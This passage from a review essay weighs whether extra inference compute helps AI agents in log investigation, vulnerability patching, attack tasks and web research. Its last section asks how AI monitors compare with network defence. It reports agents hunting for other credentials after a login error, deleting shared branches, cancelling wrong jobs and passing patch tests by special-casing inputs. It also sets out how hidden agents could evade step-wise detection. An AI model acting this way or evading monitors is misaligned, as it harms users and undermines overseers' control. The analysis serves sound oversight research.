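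Later searches found less new evidence. In 65% of MiniMax-M3's partly successful runs, and 88% of MiniMax-M2's, the last find came in the first half of the searches. If finds came at a steady rate, the last one would usually come late. In more than half of its runs, Astra was still finding new evidence in the second half, so it may have had more to gain from continuing. Some late searches also serve a purpose that isn't counted here, such as confirming an earlier finding.

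Raising the output limit hardly changed how much the agents did. Most of the models had a limit of 50,000 output tokens, and only DeepSeek v4 Pro regularly came close to it. When Wang and colleagues gave the five MiniMax models a limit twenty times higher, MiniMax-M3's median output rose only from 26,000 to 27,100 tokens. The agents left almost all of the extra budget unused, as they did when the limit was doubled on BOTS. The paper does not report coverage under the higher limit.

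### More turns and more attempts

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of budget better, by varying how many times an agent could query the logs. The benchmark has 589 test questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company that uses Microsoft's cloud. The agent starts from one alert and has to find a linked fact, such as which account created a suspicious email rule. A right answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that contains an intermediate finding earns 0.4 points if that finding is the step just before the answer, and less if it is an earlier step.

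Scores rose steeply as the turn limit increased from 5 to 15, then levelled off between 15 and 25. OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, scored about 0.07 with 5 turns and 0.37 with 25. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash started at about the same level and reached 0.3. The smallest models gained less.

One of GPT-4o's successful runs suggests why agents achieve so little in five turns. The agent doesn't know how the 57 log tables are organised, and it needed 16 steps to answer a question. It used five of them to list the tables or look up their columns, and two more on queries that failed with an error. The scoring also exaggerates the early gain from more turns, because an agent that reaches the limit before submitting an answer gets no credit.

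Wu and colleagues compared several ways of helping three models from 2024 and early 2025. They gave the agent more turns, three worked examples, or rules and examples drawn from earlier runs. They also let it try up to three times and counted the best attempt.

| Setup | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, 15 turns | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.219 |
| Plain prompt, 25 turns | 0.293 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
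| Worked examples, 15 turns | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| Rules and examples from earlier runs, 15 turns | 0.390 | 0.311 | 0.265 |
| Worked examples, best of three attempts | 0.563 | 0.423 | 0.378 |

Better instructions helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about four to five times as much as ten more turns did. But the reasoning model o3-mini gained more from the extra turns than from better instructions. The rules and examples in the better instructions made GPT-4o's prompts longer and raised its cost per question by about 60%, although it needed fewer turns.

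Repeated attempts produced the largest gains. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.29 with one attempt to 0.62 with ten, slightly above the 0.606 that Claude Opus 4.5, released a year and a half later, scored in one attempt. GPT-4o's score was still rising at ten attempts, though more slowly. These results are clear evidence that extra compute can produce better investigations.

But the researchers used the true score to decide whether to retry and which attempt to keep, and an analyst investigating a real incident could not do that.

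The gain is also much larger than the gain from a second run in APTInvestBench. Each ExCyTIn-Bench question is about one fact, which a weak agent can miss through a single bad query that it might avoid on the next run. APTInvestBench requires an account of a whole intrusion, including actions that agents miss on every run. This explanation is a guess, because the models and scoring also differ.

### When the evidence is already on the table

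Longer reasoning should help most with recognition. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested that stage almost in isolation by giving models the evidence and asking multiple-choice questions about it. The benchmark, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, has 609 questions about records of malware running in a test environment and 588 about reports on hacking groups. A question may have several correct options, and a model must select all of them and no others.

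Models answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of the other questions. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not have the large advantage here that they have in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suggest that the models had not been trained to reason about security evidence.

This is weak evidence about compute. The study compared different models at their default settings and never varied how long one model reasoned. All the models predate GPT-5 and Claude 4. The result does show that much of the difficulty remains even when models are given the evidence. Shortening the malware records made little difference to the scores, so their length was probably not the main obstacle.

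*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests searching and interpretation together. Its benchmark, SIABench, has 229 questions about 25 incidents, and the agent examines network captures, memory dumps and suspicious files with the tools an analyst would use. The researchers rewrote questions that gave too much away. For example, they ask whether there is any evidence of a port scan and, if so, where it came from, rather than which address carried out the scan.

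The best of eleven models answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 87% of the questions about easy memory dumps and 33% of those about hard ones. None of the study's seven research questions concerns budgets, but Jajodia and colleagues report that context limits prevented GPT-4o from completing 11 of the incidents and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from completing seven. They cite these failures to justify having the agent summarise long tool output piece by piece.

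### The parts of tool discipline

Kassianik and colleagues think that tool discipline, which covers several habits, matters more than budget in investigations. Researchers have measured some of these habits but have seldom changed one while keeping everything else the same.

Of the stages where agents might lose evidence, learning how the logs are organised is the best supported. Across the models in ExCyTIn-Bench, the share of queries that ran and returned something correlated with the score at 0.86. This doesn't prove that successful queries cause higher scores, because better models may both write better queries and reason better. A direct test would give the agent a description of the tables in advance. Wu and colleagues chose not to do this because describing the tables' roughly 1,700 columns would have made the prompt very long.

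The evidence for narrowing queries is less direct. The rules that helped GPT-4o were to restrict its searches to the time of the incident and to the accounts, devices and alerts already linked to it. With them, the agent scored higher and used 9 turns on average instead of 11. But it also received examples, so the effect of the narrower searches alone is unknown. A search can also be too narrow. In the 16-step run, a search for the exact second of a login returned nothing, and the agent found the record only after widening the search to the whole day.

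Most of the evidence on validation comes from failures. Wang and colleagues reviewed 17 reports that mentioned a particular attack action and found an unsupported detail in five, no further problem in four, and no clear answer in eight. GPT-5.6 Sol did check its evidence well in its network-only investigation of Spyder. It found two downloaded programs that might have been the malware, traced them to a different computer, and dropped the idea.

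An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for such checks. Discarding every claim with a confidence below 0.9 removed 57% of the citations to harmless records from DeepSeek v4 Pro's reports, but also 54% of the actions the reports had proved. The same filter removed 7% of the proved actions from Sol's reports and none of the citations to harmless records. Using extra compute on many candidate findings would therefore require a better filter than the agent's own confidence.

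It is easy to count when agents stop, but hard to judge whether they stopped at the right time. In ExCyTIn-Bench, smaller models such as GPT-4.1-nano submitted answers more often than o4-mini but scored lower, which suggests that they stopped too soon. In APTInvestBench, some agents ran many more searches after they last found something, which suggests that they went on too long. Apart from imposing turn limits, neither study made agents stop earlier or later to test the effect.

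### Training, tools and log access

Newer models have improved investigation more than longer runs have. With a limit of 25 turns, the best score in ExCyTIn-Bench rose from 0.293 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Raising the limit from 15 to 25 turns added 0.03 to 0.08 to the scores of the three models in the table.

Better training can also lead a model to use more of its budget. MiniMax-M3 proved seven times as many actions as MiniMax-M2 in the same harness, but wrote about three times as much. Models can improve without using more budget, as Astra's short and accurate investigations show.

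Training agents on investigations has not yet worked in this setting. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 253 successful runs, and its overall score barely changed (0.293 to 0.298). It did worse on two attacks left out of the training. On one of them its score fell from 0.364 to 0.091, a difference of about three answers, since that attack has only 11 questions. The researchers suggest trying reinforcement learning instead, for which the benchmark's partial credit would be useful.

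The harness made little difference to the final result. MiniMax-M3 proved between 27% and 32% of the actions with each of four harnesses, and the uncertainty interval for every pairwise difference includes zero. The Ref-ReAct harness retrieved the least evidence but kept 89% of it in the report, compared with 69% for Codex. This was partly because it cited about twice as many records per proved action, many of them harmless. When Wang and colleagues randomly cut all reports on an intrusion to the same number of citations, Ref-ReAct fell from first place to last.

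A fixed procedure may help more than a general-purpose harness. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) divides threat hunting into 30 tasks in a set order, with nine kinds of operation, and reports better results than open-ended reasoning.

An agent's score can depend heavily on which logs it sees. In ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with 15 turns and all the logs for an incident. It scored 0.459 with only the alerts that security software had already raised, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. The benchmark's questions are based on the alert tables, which favours the alerts-only version, and an agent with only alerts would miss any attack that didn't trigger one. Giving the agent all 44 days of records instead of those from one incident lowered its score only slightly, from 0.260 to 0.248, probably because most questions mention when the attack took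 place.

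## Defensive tasks that are searches, and attacks that hit other limits

Agents that investigate logs often work from incomplete records and can't confirm their conclusions, but these problems don't come from defence itself. A defender looking for flaws in her own software can test whether each suspected attack works. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed usually can't see which alerts he has set off. Security tasks may therefore be better sorted by whether the agent can easily check success and whether it can get the information it needs than by whether they are offensive or defensive.

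| | Information within reach | Information out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Success is cheap to check | Attack: capturing the flag in a CTF. Defence: probing one's own cloud systems for a way in | Attack: opening an encrypted file without its long random key. Defence: stopping a crash in a supplier's program without its source code |
| Success is hard to check | Attack: no good example. Defence: repairing the cause of a flaw without changing anything else the program does | Attack: avoiding monitoring that the attacker cannot see. Defence: reconstructing an intrusion from incomplete logs |

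One cell has no attack example because evaluators usually build attack tests around a flag or some similar proof of success. Extra compute should help most in the top left cell. It should help little in the right-hand column until someone supplies the missing information. A defender can move a task to another cell by keeping better logs or building a better test. The table does not account for ability, so an agent can fail in any cell because it lacks the skill.

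### Searching one's own systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute attacked a test copy of its own research platform. The institute assumed the intruder had an ordinary researcher's access, and compared three ways of using AI models to look for flaws.

Having a coding agent read the platform's source code was the easiest method to set up. It produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many of the flaws were less serious than the agent had said or were impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and others had safeguards elsewhere in the code that the agent had not checked. Sorting the reports took so long that this method used the most human time overall.

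The other methods attacked the running system, either with an autonomous agent or with a security researcher approving each of the model's actions. Both found a five-step attack that let one user reach other users' data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

All three methods had the same defender and target, but only the agents on the running system could see whether an attack worked. More compute for the source-code review might mainly have produced more reports for the engineers to sort. AISI expects larger budgets to reveal more flaws, but it bases this on its earlier attack research and did not vary the budget in this exercise.

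*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on attack and defence tasks that used the same software. The tasks covered 25 real systems with 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

| Task | What the agent must do | Success, lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find a flaw without being told where it is, and write a working exploit | 0% to 12.5% |
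| Exploit | Write a working exploit for a flaw described in a report | 32.5% to 67.5% |
| Patch | Repair a flaw described in a report | 35% to 90% |

Detect is both an offensive and a defensive task, since a criminal and a paid security researcher would search in the same way. Detect and Exploit both end in a working exploit, but agents did far worse on Detect. The main difference is how much the agents know at the start. When the study's researchers told them the general category of the flaw, such as a missing permission check, the agents' combined rewards for detection rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

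Zhang and colleagues compare this hint to extra inference compute. There are fewer than 1,000 categories, so an operator could run the agent once for each. That could multiply the cost several hundredfold, and it would work only because trying the exploit separates most real finds from false ones. Each agent's token cost was already about two to nine times as high for detection as for exploitation.

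The comparison between Exploit and Patch depends on the agent. Three commercial coding agents repaired 87.5% to 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5% to 57.5%, perhaps because their file-editing tools suit repair work. The researchers' own five agents did about equally well at both tasks, so testing only the commercial agents would have suggested that AI favours defence more clearly than the full results do. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the study did not vary the budget.

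Newer agents are much better at finding flaws, but spending more does not reliably improve their results. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the source code of real programs and asked for an input that would crash each one. An agent can check an input with little compute by running the program. With the same model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, the OpenCode agent solved all ten tasks for a total of $8.58, while the agent that comes with Cybench solved five for $49.34.

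Failure probably explains part of the higher cost, because an agent that never finds a crash keeps using tokens until it gives up or reaches the two-hour limit. Across 200 runs, four agents used about 60% of their tokens understanding the code and working out how to trigger a flaw, and most failures arose at the same stages. A crash confirms that the agent has succeeded but does not help it decide where to look. Lu and colleagues also suspect that the Cybench agent had to repeat work because it cut off old parts of its history. They built a tool that keeps a lasting record of the evidence an agent has found, which reduced costs on 20 tasks by 18% for one agent and 24% for another without reducing success.

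### Repairs that only stop the crash

Writing a patch looks like another search in which checking each attempt takes little compute. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a typical design. After each edit, a program compiles the code, replays the input that caused the crash and runs the project's existing tests. If anything fails, the agent sees the output and tries again, for up to 150 turns. The run ends with the first patch that passes.

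Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *PatchBench* that such a pass can mean little. They asked eleven agents to fix 213 flaws in C and C++ programs and gave them a crashing input for each. They then tested the patches on related crashing inputs that the agents had not received, and on harmless inputs, where the patched program had to behave exactly like a correctly repaired version.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but correctly repaired only 59.2%. Raising its spending cap from $5 to $15 per task increased the correct repair rate to 61.5%, and raising the cap to $25 added nothing. Two other agents gained 1.4 and 2.3 points. At $25, the cap cut off no more than 1.4% of any agent's tasks, so nearly all the failed runs ended before reaching it.

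The crash test is another imperfect checker, since only about 61% of the patches that stopped the original crash were right (59.2/97.2). The agent already produces such a patch almost every time, so a larger budget would have to produce better patches, not many more of them. But once a patch passes the crash test, the agent has no reason to keep working.

A flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, shows the difference. When a function call has fifteen or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list, but in one case it didn't. The program then read an ordinary value as if it were a list, and crashed. The developers fixed the compiler, whereas an agent added a check where the program crashed. The check stopped that crash but left other functions open to the same error, and the patched program could also silently use the wrong arguments.

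Local checks of this kind account for 41 of the 81 cases where the best agent stopped the crash but failed the fuller tests. Other agents rewrote code in ways that changed its output, and one removed a whole feature. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) adds that agents can pass by treating the test input as a special case or by finding the answer in the project's version history.

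PatchBench is harder than ordinary repair work, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose causes lie outside the functions involved in the crash. BountyBench checks patches less thoroughly, using one exploit and tests of the system's normal functions, so its patch scores probably include some repairs that would fail closer inspection.

A defender can improve the check by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs to find ones that crash it. The researchers typically found a few dozen new crashing inputs with twenty minutes of fuzzing per flaw. Checking that a patch preserves normal behaviour is harder, because outside a benchmark nobody has a correctly repaired version to compare it with. A defender can compare the patched program with the unpatched one, but the unpatched one may also behave wrongly.

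### Web research with answers that are easy to check

Investigation can also benefit a lot from more compute when the answer is easy to check. BrowseComp is a set of web-research questions that each give several clues to something obscure. One asks for a 1992 video game and gives clues about other games in its series, including which was the first to have a Chinese dub. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but checking a suggested title takes only a few.

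*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He et al., 2025) tested three models on 100 of these questions. GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, needed about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. It tended to stop before using all its available calls. When the researchers told it to continue after its first answer, its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, but making agents continue much longer in a single attempt eventually lowered their accuracy.

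Independent attempts had more effect. The share of questions that GLM-4.5 answered correctly at least once rose from 16% with one attempt to 67% with 32. If every question had been equally hard, 32 attempts would have solved more than 99%, so the model evidently failed some questions repeatedly.

The next obstacle was choosing the right answer from several attempts. A majority vote among eight attempts was right 35.7% of the time. Adding 24 more attempts took about 560 further tool calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. When Zeng and colleagues instead had the model check the first eight answers, accuracy rose to 45% with about 100 further calls.

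*FineVerify* (2026) divides each question into separate requirements and checks every candidate answer against them. On 150 questions from a related benchmark, it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 53.3% with one attempt to 64.0% with four. The best other way of choosing among four attempts reached 63.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on this method.

These results count against the idea that investigation as such gains little from compute. However, a BrowseComp question lists the conditions that a right answer must meet, and an analyst investigating a break-in has no such list. She can confirm that a particular account logged in from a particular address more easily than she can confirm that the intruder did nothing else. Narrow questions about an incident are more like BrowseComp questions, which may be why repeated attempts helped so much on ExCyTIn-Bench's questions about single facts.

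### Attacks that stall

An attack can have a clear goal and still stall because the agent makes poor decisions. Tung, Shi and colleagues, who work at a cyber test centre of the Singapore Armed Forces, wanted to automate the planning of attacks for training exercises (*AEGIS*, 2026). They first tried two existing agents, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a network of 46 machines. Each agent had three runs, lasting 2 to 5.5 hours. Both explored the network well, but only one gained a foothold, and it did not spread to other machines.

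The agents kept track of what they were doing, but they dismissed options without testing them, stayed with unpromising ones for too long and failed to prepare for setbacks they could have foreseen. One kept repeating the same recovery step instead of fixing the cause. Agents can use a larger budget to repeat these mistakes as easily as to make progress.

The diagnosis depends on the researchers' judgment of what a skilled person would have done. Infrastructure problems ended the runs, so longer runs might have gone further. But the same model's progress on The Last Ones also levelled off early, which makes lack of time a less likely explanation.

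The researchers' own system, AEGIS, has full access to the network and tests each step of an attack separately before combining the steps. Exercise designers can therefore give the agent the information and easy checks that an outside attacker usually lacks.

*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that attack websites through the screen, as a person would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, solved 4 of 36 tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 4 with 50 and 6 with 100. The gain from 50 to 100 steps is 5.6 percentage points, but two extra tasks are too few to establish a trend. The only other model tested at all three limits solved none.

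The agents often noticed useful clues but didn't act on them, or repeated nearly the same scan. Given only screenshots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5.3 security tools per attempt and solved one task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 2.3 and solved four. In Kassianik and colleagues' investigation exercise, the model with the best score also made far fewer searches than most of the others. Using tools selectively seems to matter for attackers too, at least with models of that generation.

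If poor judgement is the problem, written advice might help more than a larger budget. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTFs with different amounts of written guidance. The model succeeded in 77.8% of runs with almost no guidance and 86.7% with the full set of procedures and lessons from earlier attempts. The 8.9-point difference is not statistically significant (interval −6.8 to +24.6).

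On one challenge, the agent did worse with the full set than with the procedures alone, apparently because one of the added lessons led it towards an unsuitable technique. Each version had only three attempts, so the difference could easily be chance.

Chacko and colleagues suggest that written guidance adds little when an agent's tools already give it quick and exact feedback. Similar guidance raised success by 4.5 points in software engineering and 51.9 points in healthcare, where feedback is slower and vaguer. Log investigation partly fits this pattern, since rules and examples helped GPT-4o on ExCyTIn-Bench but helped o3-mini much less. The researchers acknowledge that the CTFs may also have been too easy to show a benefit. The feedback explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by varying feedback and guidance separately.

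### Refusals

In BountyBench, OpenAI's coding agent refused 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, while the other agents rarely refused. The researchers suspect that the coding agent's built-in instructions caused the higher refusal rates, since their own prompts presented the work as legitimate security research. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for one of their agents partly because it refused less often.

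Trying again may get past an occasional refusal, but it won't get past a filter that blocks a whole category of content, as happened to some models on Cybench. In that case, the user needs different access or a different model.

Defenders also run into these filters, because attack records contain the attack itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous agent system broke in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. AI models that sort the company's security telemetry helped detect the intrusion.

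The responders then used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. The agents took hours, instead of the usual days, to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

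Hugging Face doesn't know which model the attacker used. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. Either way, the attacker was not following a usage policy. The company says it is not arguing against safeguards, and advises defenders to choose and test a model of their own before they need it.

The account shows that AI can speed up a large log investigation. It gives no error rate and doesn't compare compute budgets, so it can't show whether more compute would have made the findings more accurate. The log also consisted of the attacker's own actions, so the agents had much less work to do in finding a few relevant records among millions of harmless ones.

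### Who gains from cheaper searches

Defenders have some advantages of their own, because they can search their code before releasing it, give their agents full access and decide which records to keep. They can also make repeated attempts risky for an attacker. During AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alert system raised no alerts, but a more advanced one flagged the agent's repeated attempts to take over credentials.

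A defender may even benefit when similar agents make the same mistakes. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the defender and the attacker each have a 90% chance of finding any given flaw. If their searches are independent, there is a 61% chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. Raising the defender's chance of finding each flaw to 99% reduces that figure to 9%. But if both sides use the same model with the same budget, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can repair those before release. The attacker then needs a better model, a larger budget or luck.

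The compute and time needed for searching reduce this advantage. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that scanning a single project can take hundreds of millions of tokens and several days. A defender has to scan every project that matters, and scan again when the code changes or a stronger model appears. An attacker can use the same amount of compute on one promising target. If success keeps rising with compute, as it does on AISI's attack tasks, a defender who stops at a modest budget will miss harder flaws that an attacker with a larger budget could find. Sharing software reduces the work for defenders, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it.

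Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it and they install the repair. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that AI makes unproven reports of flaws easy to produce, so the people who review reports and release repairs become the bottleneck. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they don't have more time when more reports arrive.

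The patching results support Pesoli's concern. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 on 2,343 attempted patches, or less than $3 each, but even the best agents left about 40% of the flaws without a correct repair. Someone still has to check which patches are correct. A defender with a limited budget may therefore gain more from tests that confirm flaws and repairs than from another round of scanning.

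## Does monitoring AI resemble defending a network?

A monitor is a model or system that reads another AI's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct. Its work looks more like investigating logs than like breaking into a network, which suggests an argument for worry:

1. A monitor has to infer from records whether an AI misbehaved, usually with no signal that confirms its verdict.
2. Tasks of that kind gain less from inference compute than searches with a checkable goal.
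3. Much of what a misbehaving agent might attempt is a search with a checkable goal, such as looking for a password that works.
4. Equal increases in compute may therefore help the monitored agent more than the monitor.

Kassianik and colleagues argue for something close to premise 2, but only for security teams. Both the extension to AI oversight and the conclusion are inferences from their work. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to the conclusion for a different reason. He welcomes OpenAI's decision to pause an internal deployment and build new safeguards, but rejects monitoring as a lasting answer if models keep getting better at escaping and hacking. His concern is more capable models, not larger inference budgets.

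### What a monitor can check

Network defenders have to work with whatever their systems recorded. The operator of an AI agent can often get better evidence, starting with the reasoning the agent writes down before it acts. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow this reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both measures. The researchers warn that changes in training or model design could end this, and that their method doesn't test models that are trying to mislead.

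Access to an agent's written reasoning can also make a monitor worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to allow a coding agent's next action. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. When the developers included those messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on real cases of agents overstepping their instructions.

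The operator also decides what to log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and lists information that logs can hold, including the input and result of each tool call, the agent's plans and its permissions. It cautions that detailed logs do not necessarily contain enough evidence. For example, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the dangerous action but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. If a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), no record of the agent's actions can show whether the request covers overwriting the project's history.

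Some misconduct should be easy to confirm by rerunning tests, but existing tests can miss a lot. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted 500 changes in software projects. Each change contradicted the documentation but passed every existing test. One replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what an evaluation score measures.

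The researchers also wrote a new test for each change, and the changed program failed it. A monitor that suspects a particular behaviour can therefore sometimes write a test and get a clear answer, though it still has to suspect the right behaviour. Premise 1 describes the search for misconduct fairly well, but it overstates how hard it is to confirm a suspicion.

### One transcript or a large log

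Much of the evidence for premise 2 comes from agents that had to find a few relevant records in a huge log, as in Wang and colleagues' APTInvestBench. A monitor that receives a short transcript doesn't need to search, because the whole transcript fits into one query.

A monitor can still fail to recognise sabotage in what it reads, and more material doesn't always help. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors often do better when they see less of the agent's reasoning and actions. A long run can also exceed the monitor's context window, and the monitor then has to search the transcript or rely on summaries, much as an investigator does.

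Premise 4 also relies on equal compute being a sensible comparison, which depends on when the monitor reads the transcript. An agent that takes a hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each, rereading its history at every step, processes about five million tokens. A monitor that reads the finished transcript once processes only 100,000, or 2% as many. A monitor that checks every action before it happens has to reread the history as often as the agent does.

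*The Agent Knew* (2026) measured the computation used by such a monitor, a 27-billion-parameter model that reasons before each verdict. Even in the best case, it used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. For agents that activate only part of their network for each token, it used 41 to 64 times as much. Directly reading the agent's internal states added about a hundred-millionth to the agent's computation. A developer with access to the model's internals can do this, but a network defender has no comparable way to monitor a human intruder.

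Compute can also go into building a monitor rather than running it. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) makes the strongest case against the pessimistic argument. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception and builds monitors, hopes to spend $10 million to $100 million building very good monitors for coding agents. It plants misconduct in records of real coding work, so that it knows roughly which runs are bad, and trains monitors on these records. Automated attackers then look for weaknesses in the monitors, and Apollo retrains them. This process gives developers feedback during training that isn't available when a monitor is in use.

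When no program can check for the misconduct, Apollo needs other monitors to label the training data, and those monitors also need good labels. Apollo tries to solve this by giving the labelling monitors more compute and extra information, such as how the misconduct was planted. That should work for the 40 or more kinds of failure in Apollo's library, but it gives less assurance about kinds that nobody has thought to plant. Apollo's early results on inference compute are also mixed. Simple ensembles, which combine several monitors' verdicts, clearly improve performance, but monitors that investigate in several steps or debate each other have not outperformed these ensembles.

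### What a misbehaving agent looks for

Some incidents in Anthropic's records are searches of the kind premise 3 describes. One agent met a login error and began looking through configuration files for other credentials. It could test whether each credential worked, so more compute would let it search more places. Other incidents were errors of judgement that involved no search. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete copies on a shared server, and another tried to cancel the job whose name looked closest to what the user meant. A larger compute budget doesn't make these errors more effective, although an agent has more chances to make them in a longer run.

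The measured gains on the agent's side also come from a narrow area. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists its reliance on cyber tasks as a limitation. More compute may affect an agent's success at other tasks, for instance producing subtly bad research, quite differently.

An agent that has to stay unnoticed also gets no feedback on whether it has raised an alarm. A small risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If each of 32 steps independently has a 2% chance of detection, the agent finishes unnoticed 52% of the time. That falls to 19% if the chance is 5% per step, and to 3% if it is 10%.

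Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) study how network defenders could detect hostile AI agents. They likewise argue that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success. But they expect hostile agents to vary their behaviour and blend in with legitimate ones, which would lower the chance of detection at every step. The steps also may not be independent, because a monitor that misinterprets the start of an attack may misinterpret the rest.

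This objection doesn't apply to the many misbehaving agents that aren't hiding. Anthropic attributes the past incidents it lists to overeager agents trying to help, and wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. An overeager agent gets full feedback on its search. It also doesn't conceal the search, which makes monitoring easier.

A monitor that blocks actions gives the agent some feedback. Anthropic's classifier returns the reason for each refusal so that the agent can find a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and requests human input, so the agent can't retry indefinitely.

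The argument is therefore strongest when an agent openly searches, over a long run, for something it can check, and the monitor has to reconstruct events from a large log. It is much weaker when the transcript is short or one alarm can stop the agent.

### Rare misconduct and false alarms

A monitor has another difficulty that most attackers don't. Nearly everything it reads is probably harmless, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, matters enormously. Let π be the share of runs that are bad, *r* the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then

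$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{r\,\pi}$$

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and flags 1% of good ones. Among a million runs, it catches 95 of the 100 bad ones and flags 9,999 good ones, or about 105 false alarms per true one. If a person takes ten minutes to check each alarm, finding those 95 runs takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work. Catching every bad run would only reduce the ratio to 100 false alarms per true one, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce it to about one.

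Axelsson made this argument for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The paper's example is a small organisation whose machines produce a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected the person in charge to learn to ignore every alarm if false ones were much more common than that.

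Something similar seems to happen to people who approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission before it acted. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

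Test results often understate the share of alarms that would be false in practice because the test sets contain so much misconduct. The best monitor in *StepShield* (2026) catches 95.4% of bad runs with a false positive rate of 5.6%. The paper reports that 60% of the monitor's alarms are real at a "realistic" misconduct rate of 8.1%. But if only 1 run in 10,000 were bad, the same monitor would raise almost 590 false alarms for each true one.

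Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors seemed good at telling attacked sessions from harmless ones, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At that attack rate, 11.7% of its alarms were real when the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% were real when the harmless sessions were harder to tell from attacks.

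An operator can reduce false alarms by using more compute to recheck flagged cases. If the first check flags 1% of runs, the second can use a hundred times as much compute per run and still use only as much in total as the first. Anthropic's classifier works this way, with a quick filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and a model that reasons at length only about the actions the filter flagged.

On 10,000 real actions, the reasoning stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, although that figure is based on only 52 cases. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the whole system would raise 48 false alarms for every true one, compared with 910 for the filter alone. The reasoning stage can't catch anything the filter let through, so all the extra compute goes into clearing harmless actions.

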